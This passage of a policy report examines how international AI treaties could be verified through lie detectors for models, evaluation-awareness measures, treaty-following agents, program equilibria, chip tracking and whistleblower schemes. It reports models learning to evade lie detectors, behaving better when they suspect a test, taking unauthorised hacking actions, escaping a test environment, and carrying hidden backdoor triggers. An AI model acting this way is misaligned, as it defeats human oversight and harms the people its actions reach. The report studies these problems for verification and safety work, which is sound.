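According to FAR.AI's summary of the work, *Avoiding AI Deception*, the researchers trained detectors on 5% of the pairs and used them to flag lies for simulated human raters. The raters preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time, since people often like a pleasing answer. When the detector had flagged the lie, they preferred the truth 88% of the time. The researchers then trained several Llama models to give the replies the raters preferred.

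How often the trained models lied depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. When it caught more than 80% of lies, the models lied less than 25% of the time. When it caught only 60 to 70%, models trained by one common method lied in more than 85% of their responses, almost always without setting off the detector. Another training method produced about half as much lying on average. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, keeping the model close to an honest original reduced the share of deceptive responses from as much as 95% to about 25%. FAR.AI recommends using only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies.

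Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the exercise with much larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in a model with one billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. The largest model's rate is encouraging but still high. False alarms could also rise to impractical levels on conversations unlike those the detectors had learned from.

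A model can pass a lie detector because the host trained it with that detector, so inspectors would want to use one that the host had never seen. But governments accepted warhead measurements partly because both sides could take the equipment apart, and a host that examines a lie detector can also copy it and train a model with it.

It could help if the host gave inspectors a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, before receiving the detector to check. If the fingerprint still matched on the day of the test, the host could not have retrained the model after receiving the detector. However, inspectors would need a new detector for each inspection, one sufficiently different from the old ones.

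### When the model suspects a test

凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes such findings as part of a wider decline in monitors' ability to catch misbehaviour.

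A model that considers whether it is being tested may not have decided that it is, and may behave the same either way. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. An investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic did not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

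The difference can affect how much inspectors learn when a model passes their test. Suppose they think it 50% likely that a model would help its government break a treaty. Such a model fails the test 90% of the time if it does not suspect a test, and always passes if it does. An honest model always passes. The table uses the two percentages above to show the possible range, although neither measures how often a model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

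| How often a treaty-breaking model suspects the test and behaves well | Chance that it passes | Probability that a model that passes would break the treaty |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 10% | 9% |
| 43% | 49% | 33% |
| 96% | 96% | 49% |

In the last row, the inspectors have learned almost nothing. Repeating the test may not help, because whether the model recognises a test probably depends on the scenario. If recognition varied at random between runs, a model that fails 3.6% of the time would have a 97% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs. But a model may recognise every staged opportunity to cheat and miss only the tests in which cheating would gain it nothing.

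In earlier UK AISI tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

A model's written reasoning does not always reveal that it suspects a test. The LessWrong essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers reading the internal activity of a Mythos model found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals. This access also lets them alter the activations directly, a technique called steering. Shulman similarly suggests finding how the model represents signs that a situation is real, activating those representations artificially, and checking whether it then misbehaves.

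A treaty interview makes the problem harder in one respect, because the inspectors ask their questions openly. A model that suspects an inspection will be right, and making the test more realistic cannot help. Inspectors could at least use a lie detector to judge whether to rely on the behavioural tests they run separately. After each test, they could ask the model whether it had thought the scenario was real, and check its answer with a probe.

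### Does the model believe what it says?

It can be hard to tell which of a model's false statements are lies, because it isn't obvious how to establish what the model believes, or whether "belief" is the right word. Researchers usually rely on a measurable substitute. The FAR.AI experiment in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* counts a response as deceptive if it directly contradicts facts given earlier in the conversation. This makes labelling easy, but a response would also count as deceptive if the model had simply misread the facts.

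Another approach is to ask the same question many times in neutral settings and then add a reason to lie. Suppose a model says in 500 neutral conversations that a program contains a security flaw, and denies it only when told that its owner will lose a contract over the flaw. Inspectors could reasonably call the denial a lie without settling what a belief is. If the answers vary across the neutral conversations, the model may have no stable belief for a detector to find.

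Researchers can also decide in advance what a model will believe. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave models contrasting beliefs to learn why they behave as they do. In an earlier experiment that Goyal and colleagues mention, teams of auditors had to find a model's hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send it messages did not.

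Methods like these could give inspectors a realistic lie to use as a reference, which they lack for human witnesses. The parties could train a model to know about an imaginary secret project and deny it, then check whether their detector catches the denial. The detector might still miss a denial about a real project. Højmark and colleagues recall an AI agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. A probe trained on planted secrets could similarly learn to detect signs of the planting rather than lying.

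Even a sincere answer may not predict what a model does. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

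The model may not have believed one of these statements, or its view may have changed between answering a question and carrying out a task. Either way, inspectors who had only asked the question would have expected the wrong behaviour. Whatever questions a treaty led them to ask, they would need to compare a model's answers with what copies of it do.

### Shulman's argument from shared evidence

In the interview with Patel, Shulman also described how lie detection for AI could build trust between governments without anyone testing politicians. Suppose researchers could read a model's thoughts and found that it was planning to take over the world if it got the chance. No government wants an AI system to overthrow it, so each would have a stronger reason to slow down. Each would also know that its rival had the same reason, even though it couldn't read the rival leaders' minds.

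The game in which states are tempted to race, because racing alone has a payoff of 5 and mutual restraint only 4, shows how this could work. Suppose a race by either state ends in an AI takeover with probability q, leaving both with nothing. The expected payoff falls from 5 to 5(1 − q) for racing alone, and from 2 to 2(1 − q) when both race. If q is above 20%, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. If q is 40%, restraint is better as long as the state is at least 55% confident that its rival will hold back.

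In this game, shared evidence raises each government's estimate of q, which lowers the confidence it needs, and also gives it grounds for more confidence. Patel added that nobody would suspect a rival of bluffing about not wanting to die. The wish to survive is a better basis for trust than a leader's promise because it would survive a change of leader, as long as the successor accepted the evidence.

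The argument assumes that both governments can see the evidence and know it is genuine. A state that wanted its rival to slow down could train a model to produce a frightening plan and then reveal the plan. The rival would want to examine the model itself, and even friendly outsiders have struggled to get such access. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. The researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

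Governments might do better to share the method. If one state publishes a test that reveals takeover plans, its rival can run the test on its own models in private and does not have to trust anyone's recording. This would also address the objection that a fault in an American model proves nothing about a Chinese one. But each government would know only its own result and would have to guess the other's.

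Both governments must also interpret the evidence the same way, and the Mythos 5 incident suggests that they might not. AISI and Anthropic cooperated, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Rival governments with a military advantage at stake would have much more reason to choose the explanation that suited them. If one government puts q at 40% and the other at 10%, the second will still be tempted to race, and the first has reason to expect it.

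Shulman acknowledges much of this. Many people in the United States still deny climate change despite overwhelming evidence, and he thinks a government determined to outpace its rivals might promote whichever scientists say there is nothing to fear. He also concedes that the evidence may never be that clear, since a model that hides its intentions during training could look friendly. Safety work could also weaken the agreement, because as researchers remove the bad behaviour from one test after another, people may round a remaining risk of 1% down to zero.

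In the game, the temptation returns much sooner, once q falls below 20%. One government might reach that point before its rival, for example because it believes it has fixed the fault in its own models. The evidence they once shared would then no longer show what each side wants, and neither could tell from it whether the other had secretly resumed work. Shulman hopes the governments will have used the extra time to set up mutual transparency, so that each can see that the other is keeping to the agreement.

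## AI agents built to obey treaties

A leader who passes a lie detector test can still change their mind later. But governments increasingly act through AI agents, and engineers can try to determine in advance what an agent will refuse to do. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes that states deploy agents that follow their instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty. If a rival could check that a state's agents work this way, it would have less need to know whether the state's leaders are sincere.

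### How an agent would refuse an order

The article sketches one version in which the agent reasons in writing before it acts. Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs, and an official tells an agent to schedule four runs, each just under the cap, and merge the results. Before accepting, the agent would:

1. look for conflicts between the treaty and the goal, or between the treaty and the steps it plans to take;
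2. find the relevant provision and work out what it could plausibly mean;
3. if the text is unclear, consult other rules of international law or a tribunal's earlier rulings, and rank the possible readings;
4. estimate how likely the action is to breach the treaty, and compare this with the level of risk that the treaty allows;
5. go ahead, or refuse and suggest a lawful alternative.

In this example the agent has to decide whether four merged runs count as one. If they probably do, it refuses.

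The permitted level of risk needs to be chosen carefully because small risks add up. An agent that accepts any action with less than a 5% chance of breaching the treaty could take 1,000 actions that each have a 4% chance, and about 40 of them would be breaches.

The agent also has to get the facts right. The article warns that an agent eager to please its government might assume unlikely facts that would make its orders lawful. Claude Mythos 5 made a similar mistake about whether its hacking targets were real.

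### Who decides what the treaty means

By default, the agents would interpret treaties according to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Convention requires a treaty to be read in good faith, giving words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Interpreters must also consider how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it.

A state could exploit this by flooding the internet with false accounts of how the parties behave. The article describes a pro-Russian network that published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. The parties could reduce the risk by limiting their agents to authenticated records.

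Some clauses will have several defensible readings, and each state will want its agents to choose the reading that favors it. The parties could give the final say to a special tribunal, which could also rule on hypothetical cases before any agent faced them. But states might leave the treaty if the tribunal strayed too far from what they had intended.

A clever agent might reason that it is exempt because the treaty binds only states. The article's simplest remedy is for the treaty to name the agents it covers. The article also recommends holding each state responsible for what its agents do.

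### Why the article calls this a commitment mechanism

The article partly responds to the problem of "henchmen", its term for AI agents that are loyal to their government and will break the law when that helps it. A human official who receives an illegal order may object to it, leak it to a journalist or worry about going to prison. A henchman would have much less reason to do any of these. It might also break a treaty without being ordered to, because it thought its government would benefit. A rival could not easily tell whether the government had ordered the violation, so even a government that meant to keep its word would struggle to prove it.

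Treaty-following agents are supposed to make cheating impossible. If such agents did most of a government's work, an official who wanted to break the treaty would have trouble finding anyone to help. Inspectors could also focus on how the agents were built, which might reveal fewer secrets than watching everything they did.

But the government can still replace its agents. The treaty could require them to make sure that every later model obeys it too, but according to the article, they would need a great deal of access and authority. Most states would probably refuse to grant this, and a misaligned agent could abuse it.

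Carl Shulman described a similar problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast when discussing AI soldiers that protect a democratic constitution. He argued that it is not enough for the soldiers to refuse illegal orders if someone can illegally reprogram them.

How much treaty-obeying agents strengthen a government's commitment depends on how long it would take to replace them. If replacing them took a year and inspectors would notice, a rival government would get a useful warning. But the agents would add little to the leader's own promise if an afternoon of extra training could make them break the treaty.

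### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied a simpler version of this idea. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Suppose two states play this way in the game where each gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. When both submit CliqueBot, both show restraint and get 4. If one submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot races, so the state that switched gets at most 2, not the 5 that makes cheating tempting.

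Neither state can gain by changing its program, so the two programs form a program equilibrium. It doesn't require the states to play repeatedly or punish each other afterwards. Human leaders can't make this kind of promise, because nobody can see how a leader will decide, and the leader can change their mind the next day.

Open code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If one state's program always races, the other can do no better than to race as well.

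*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an irrelevant change to one copy of CliqueBot, such as an added comment, would make the other defect. Rival governments are unlikely to run identical software, so they would need a more flexible program.

*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) describes one option, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other if they have enough time to find the proof, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's and their code may differ. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P were provable, each program would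 find the proof and cooperate, which would make P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable.

Nobody can prove much about how a large AI model will behave, so a method from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) may be more relevant. It uses a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. In the game above, a state that always raced against such a program would get 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 2, or 2.15, far less than the 4 it would get by cooperating.

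Simulation works even if nobody understands the other program, but it requires a copy to run. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that simulation can leave players worse off by making new threats possible. For example, a state with a copy of its rival's negotiating agent could test thousands of threats on the copy to find the most effective one.

Language models can already play these games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that adapted to an opponent's code, and a population of models with cooperative, deceptive and selfish goals reached approximate program equilibria.

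A treaty is harder. In the games, the program a player submits is always the one that plays, but a state could show inspectors one model and use another. Even if inspectors had the right model, they could not learn what it would do by reading its billions of weights, the way they could by reading a few lines of code.

### Checking that it is the same model

Inspectors can check that the model in everyday use is the one they tested by comparing the digital fingerprints of the two. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running the model inside a protected part of the chip, which calculates the fingerprint and signs it with a secret key. To fake a match, the host would have to extract the key or otherwise defeat the chip's security. The report warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government.

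Matching fingerprints show that two models are identical, but not how the host made them. To check this, inspectors could ask for a full training record and rerun randomly chosen parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust. If a rerun produces the weights in the record, that part of the record is probably genuine.

Suppose the record has 1,000 parts and inspectors repeat 50. If the host falsified 60 parts, the inspectors have about a 96% chance of checking at least one of them. If it falsified only one, perhaps to hide a short burst of extra training at the end, the chance is 5%. Inspectors should therefore always repeat the final stage, where a small change is least likely to be undone by later training.

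### Hidden triggers

Even a completely accurate training record might include data that taught the model to change sides when it received a password. Shulman explains that such a model would behave normally until it received an input that would never come up by chance. Inspectors could not find the password by guessing, because there are about 2 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 letters, and trying a billion every second for a century would cover less than a billionth of them.

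Inspectors could search the training data, but *Treaty-Following AI* cites research showing that poisoned data can work however large the full dataset is, so even a few bad documents could matter.

Shulman compares the problem to buying foreign software. If the CIA had put a back door in Windows, Russia and China could not be sure of finding it by inspecting the code. A back door would be a good reason to stop using the software, but a search that found none would prove little. He doubts that full access to the source code and records of every meeting between the programmers would be enough, because people have deliberately hidden flaws in open-source projects. Still, more records would give a cheat more chances to make a mistake.

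He thinks the problem will be hardest while one country is well ahead. The leader won't want to hand over the model that gives it bargaining power, and its rival will be less able to examine the model anyway. Once the technology is mature, each side could train its own model and ask it for advice.

Governments have reasons to defend against hidden triggers even without a treaty. Shulman imagines a contractor that supplies AI systems to the US military and can take control of them with a code word. He would like researchers to find ways to detect triggers or make them harmless, perhaps through further training or by having several models vote on each decision. Under a treaty, the rival could supply one of the voting models, which the host's code word would not affect. But the host would then have a foreign model inside its systems, and that model might have a hidden trigger too.

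*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that it could take "1–100? years" to develop models that reliably refuse to help break agreements. The range is wide partly because the state trying to defeat the safeguard may be the one that trains the model, and it might spend more on defeating the safeguard than on the original training.

### Questioning the model about its orders

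Inspectors could also use a lie detector while questioning an agent. They might ask whether anyone has told it to ignore the treaty, or whether it has worked on a training run missing from the host's declaration. If the detector was reliable enough, an honest no would be useful evidence. But a fresh copy would have no record of the agent's past work, so its no would not be useful evidence. Inspectors would therefore need to choose an agent already in use, without warning, and freeze its state.

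This would not help much with hidden triggers. A model that has never received its password may not know it has one, so it could sincerely say that nothing would make it break the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that models can describe some features of their own behaviour, but that researchers disagree about whether this is real introspection.

### Cross-examination by a weaker model

If a state is behind in AI, its own models may be too weak to find a flaw in its rival's best model. Shulman suggests that the weaker models could still get useful answers from the stronger one, because checking an argument is often easier than coming up with one. For example, a pocket calculator can confirm a number's factors by multiplying them, even if a much larger computer took days to find them.

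The weaker model would question the stronger one and demand evidence it could check itself. The stronger model would have to follow rules that make lying difficult, such as stating its predictions before an experiment, running the experiment on camera and keeping its answers consistent. In a treaty inspection, it might have to account for every hour of computing at a data centre, while the weaker model compared that account with electricity readings and repeated a sample of the work.

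Researchers can test the rules by rewarding a strong model for getting a lie past a weaker judge. Shulman cites an early experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which GPT-4 tried to hide back doors in computer code. The researchers tried procedures for getting correct programs without back doors. They made some progress, but the procedures were not perfect.

Cross-examination suits claims that the weaker model can break into small pieces and check. A claim that the host country has no secret data centre is much harder to check, because even a complete account of its declared computers leaves out any it did not declare. Shulman himself expects cross-examination to close only part of the gap between a trusted model and an untrusted one.

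### An AI system as a witness

An AI agent that had worked on a covert project could be a very good witness. Unlike the Iraqi scientists, it would have no family for the government to threaten. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests logging what AI systems do when they help to make chips or develop algorithms, and letting a trusted verifier read the logs. A treaty could also require agents to report violations themselves, but few governments would want to use agents that inform on them. They might be more willing to let an agent answer a few agreed questions.

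The host could retrain the agent or edit its logs before the inspectors arrived. To make this harder, the host could give them a fingerprint of each day's logs that evening. If the inspectors later asked for the logs from ten days of their choice, any edited logs would not match their fingerprints. The host could still write false logs on the day, but only before it knew what the inspectors would ask.

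It could also limit what each agent saw. One agent might clean the data, another might test the network, and a third might schedule a job labelled "weather forecasting". *Treaty-Following AI* warns that even treaty-following agents might each judge their own part lawful when the whole project was not. Inspectors could reconstruct the project by questioning all of the agents, but only if they knew which ones to question.

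The simplest way to avoid creating a witness is to run another model, with no treaty training, on chips that inspectors don't know about, so that checking the declared agents reveals nothing. The article suggests that states would probably struggle to hide data centres from spies and power-grid monitoring. Another safeguard would be to block unapproved models on nearly all AI chips, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates would take two to six years to develop. Either way, inspectors would have to find most of the chips before they could rely on AI witnesses, although hidden chips are one of the main things they would want witnesses to reveal.

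The host would also have to keep the project secret from its ordinary agents. If those agents handled the government's purchasing, accounts and electricity supply, the host might have to give some of this work back to people, whom inspectors could then interview.

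## Draft AI agreements and violations that leave no physical trace

By December 2026 the United States and China were talking about AI safety, but no agreement limited how either country develops AI. In September they had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would use the dialogue to share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation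 and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen points out that neither government has explained how this will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

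Outsiders would struggle to check this promise. A missile battery looks the same whether an officer or a program decides when to fire, and a software update could remove the officer's role overnight. The people who operate the battery would know, so inspectors could learn something by questioning them. But "involved" might mean that an officer studies every target or merely presses a button when the program recommends firing, and a lie detector can't show which the two leaders meant.

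Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What chip tracking can establish

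Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements. The most detailed is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to halt the development of superintelligence. It would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and require countries to move any group of AI chips exceeding the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

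Inspectors at these facilities could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some declared jobs to check that the computers had done what their owners claimed. They could also slow the connections between chips, which would prevent large training runs while letting people use existing models.

Verification is easier because few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the memory they need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Inspectors would still have to find chips sold before the agreement, and China is developing its own supply chain.

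How easily they could find a hidden cluster depends on its size. The table gives Scher and colleagues' judgements of this and the time each cluster would need for a run at the 10^24 limit. The times are scaled from their estimate for 16 chips and don't account for the efficiency lost when more chips work together.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Chance of finding it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---:|---|---:|
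| 100,000 | Easy to find | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easy to find | 1 day |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | May be quite difficult to find | 4 months |
| 16 | Difficult to find | 2 years |

The third row is the worrying one, because a cluster that inspectors might miss could complete the largest permitted run in under two weeks, then start a banned one. Satellites are most useful for the top two rows, where the buildings are large and use a lot of power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as only a supplement, since a state could build underground or even underwater. They add that few companies know how to build a data centre underwater, so hiring one would increase the number of people who might reveal the project.

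Baker and colleagues' main proposal has six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, so using several would provide backup.

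The technical layers need years of work. Current chips are not secure enough, and precise monitoring might require making and installing a separate device for every chip, or millions in total. States could start using the human layers much sooner. But the whole proposal covers only computing that uses thousands of chips for months, and some research that states might want to ban needs far less computing.

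### Research on eight chips

Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, another MIRI researcher, of the new algorithms behind two models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these algorithms with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Eight chips is half the number the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

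Small improvements in training efficiency can compound. If a secret programme tripled its training efficiency every year, roughly the recent rate for the whole field, its training would be 81 times as efficient after four years. Sixteen chips could then do in nine days what would have taken them two years at the start.

A secret programme would probably progress more slowly than that. Scher informally estimates that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its previous level. Researchers also eventually need more chips to test ideas at a larger scale, because many that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

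A cheating state might want to borrow those chips from a declared data centre. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs there and look for unpublished methods. They could also test new models for unexplained improvements. Neither check would work if the state did all its training on hidden chips and kept the resulting models secret.

Until then, the main evidence would be the researchers' notes, code and knowledge. A search could find the notes, but inspectors need a reason to search a particular office, and questioning people might provide one.

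### How the proposals treat lie detection

Eight of Scher's 28 mechanisms are for uncovering covert projects. Scher informally ranks these eight by benefits and drawbacks, with whistleblowers first, interviews fourth and lie detection seventh, ahead of only sting operations. Scher still recommends that governments sponsor research into lie detection and use it as extra screening when they question researchers and officials.

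Baker and colleagues accept that a better lie detector could make interviews fairly robust, but they decline to recommend developing one because governments could abuse it. They would instead rely on inconsistencies between people's answers, since a large group may struggle to tell the same false story.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in related fields. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct such as threats or bribes. But this would put one of that government's officials in the room, and the presence of such officials made Iraqi scientists' answers hard to trust. *Article IX*, another version of the same part of the treaty, would have an international agency conduct the interviews and also let it monitor where researchers go. Neither version mentions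 lie detectors.

### Questioning 20,000 researchers

Suppose a country has 20,000 AI researchers, 200 of whom work on a covert project and deny it, and a detector catches 90% of their lies. The table shows how many people the detector would flag on average if its errors were independent.

| People questioned | False positive rate | Flags with a covert project | Flags if everyone complies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
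| 1,000 at random | 5% | about 58 | 50 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.1% | 10 | 1 |
| All 20,000 | 5% | 1,170 | 1,000 |
| All 20,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 20 |

In the first row, a random sample of 1,000 people would include about ten from the project, and the detector would catch nine of them. It would also flag about 50 honest people, though that number would typically vary by seven in either direction by chance. If inspectors raised the alarm at 62 or more flags, an honest country would set it off about 5% of the time and the cheating country only about a third of the time.

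If the false positive rate were instead 0.1%, inspectors could raise the alarm at five flags, which would catch the cheating country 97% of the time and accuse an honest one less than 1% of the time. In the cheating country, about nine of the ten people flagged would be hiding something, so inspectors would also have good leads.

Orlansky hoped that more interviews could make up for a less accurate detector, and the third row partly supports him. Questioning everyone would be a big job, but it would take fewer tests than American federal polygraph examiners gave in 1982. The gap of 170 flags is more than five times the typical variation, so chance could not explain it.

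But inspectors have to know how many flags to expect from an honest country. If the true false positive rate were 5.85% instead of 5%, an honest country would also produce 1,170 flags. To measure a 5% rate to within 0.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, inspectors would need about 11,400 interviews with people they knew to be honest. Those people would also have to react like the researchers being inspected. A diplomatic crisis that made everyone more nervous could easily raise the false positive rate by a percentage point.

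The host could also tamper with the measurement. If it supplied the honest volunteers, it could tell some of them to tense their muscles during the test, raising the measured false-positive rate to 6%. Inspectors would then expect 1,200 flags from an honest country, so 1,170 would look reassuring.

Inspectors may learn more by choosing the right people to question than by questioning everyone. Scher and colleagues quote the head of Amazon's advanced AI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Suppose inspectors could name the 150 researchers in a country whom a covert project would most want, and 15 had joined it. Even with a 5% false positive rate, questioning all 150 would flag about 20 people, compared with seven or eight if there were no covert project. But the host could draw up the same list and staff its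 project with less famous people.

Inspectors would also need permission to follow up. The draft treaty allows a surprise inspection only if its Executive Council agrees by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, although Scher notes that no country has ever requested one.

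### Coaching makes errors spread together

These calculations assume that each witness's result is independent of the others. But a government that prepares its witnesses would probably give them all the same training, so they would either all beat the detector or all fail.

Suppose inspectors think there is an even chance that the host has found a method of beating the detector that always works. If it hasn't, the detector catches 90% of lies as before. Overall, a liar has a 45% chance of failing the test. If the results were independent, the chance of ten liars all passing would be about 1 in 400. But if all ten have had the same training, the chance is about 1 in 2.

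Inspectors would gain more from using several detectors that measure different things than from questioning more people, provided no single method could beat them all. They could also choose witnesses at short notice, though a government that takes the project seriously would coach everyone on the day they joined.

Coaching creates more evidence, because somebody has to teach the method and 200 people have to keep the lessons secret. Interviewers could usefully ask whether anyone had prepared them for the interview, although the training would presumably cover that question too.

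### Why whistleblowers may be more useful

A whistleblower programme needs only one person who wants to reveal the secret, whereas a lie detector has to work on witnesses who want to keep it. If each of the 200 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87%. The real chance may be much lower because the government would pick loyal people and watch them.

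A whistleblower can also say where the chips are, who pays for them and what the project has achieved, whereas a positive result from a lie detector suggests only that one answer was false. Whistleblowers may invent things, as some Iraqi defectors did, but inspectors can check details such as the chips' location.

Governments already encourage reports by paying for them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects from the companies they expose, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty might not produce fines to share, in which case member states would have to fund the rewards themselves. Scher and colleagues warn that this could look like paying citizens to betray their country.

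Their draft would require members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, and would treat retaliation as a violation of the treaty. It would also void contract terms, such as non-disclosure clauses, that limit people's right to report violations. These protections would help most once someone has left the country. Someone still inside has to contact the inspectors first, possibly from a flat or office that the government has bugged.

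Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit a building the inspectors control, whether or not they have anything to report, so that the government can't tell which of them had reported something. Inspectors might also show employees some of their employer's declarations. An electrician who had never heard of a covert project could then notice that a building listed as a warehouse used as much power as a small town.

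The same visits could serve as interviews, but adding a lie detector might make them less useful. People considering speaking up might stay away if they feared the machine would expose them before they had decided. The host would also want a recording in case of a false alarm, but a whistleblower needs there to be no recording.

Lie detection might be more useful after someone reports a violation. People who want inspectors to believe them have a reason to volunteer for a test, and inspectors would be testing a few specific claims instead of thousands of denials. Someone who made up a report could still pass, so inspectors would have to keep checking the addresses they are given.

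### Refusing to answer

The draft treaty would require countries to penalise banned research, and Scher thinks the penalties could include prison. An inspector who asks researchers whether they have done any of it is therefore asking some of them to confess to a crime. The US Constitution's Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives similar protection to anyone facing a criminal charge. Since 1988, US law has also barred most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, so Congress might have to pass a new law before inspectors could test everyone at an AI company.

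One safeguard would be a promise not to use witnesses' answers or test results to prosecute them. The promise would also have to cover prosecution under secrecy laws, because a government that ordered the research is more likely to punish someone for revealing it than for doing it. The draft treaty forbids prosecuting people who report violations in good faith, but it is less clear whether this would protect someone who denied the project and was found to be lying by a machine.

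A right to refuse would make the count less informative. Suppose 5% of honest researchers refuse on principle, and everyone on the covert project refuses on orders. If inspectors invite 1,000 people at random, about 60 will refuse in the cheating country and 50 in the honest one. These counts are almost the same as those with the 5% false positive rate, and even a perfect detector wouldn't change them.

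Treating every refusal as suspicious would solve this problem, but it would take away the right to refuse. A fairer rule would punish a government that told people to refuse, without punishing the people themselves. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a state's failure to cooperate as a violation in itself. Inspectors would then have to prove that the government had given the order, perhaps with help from another whistleblower.

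### Protecting secrets from the interviewers

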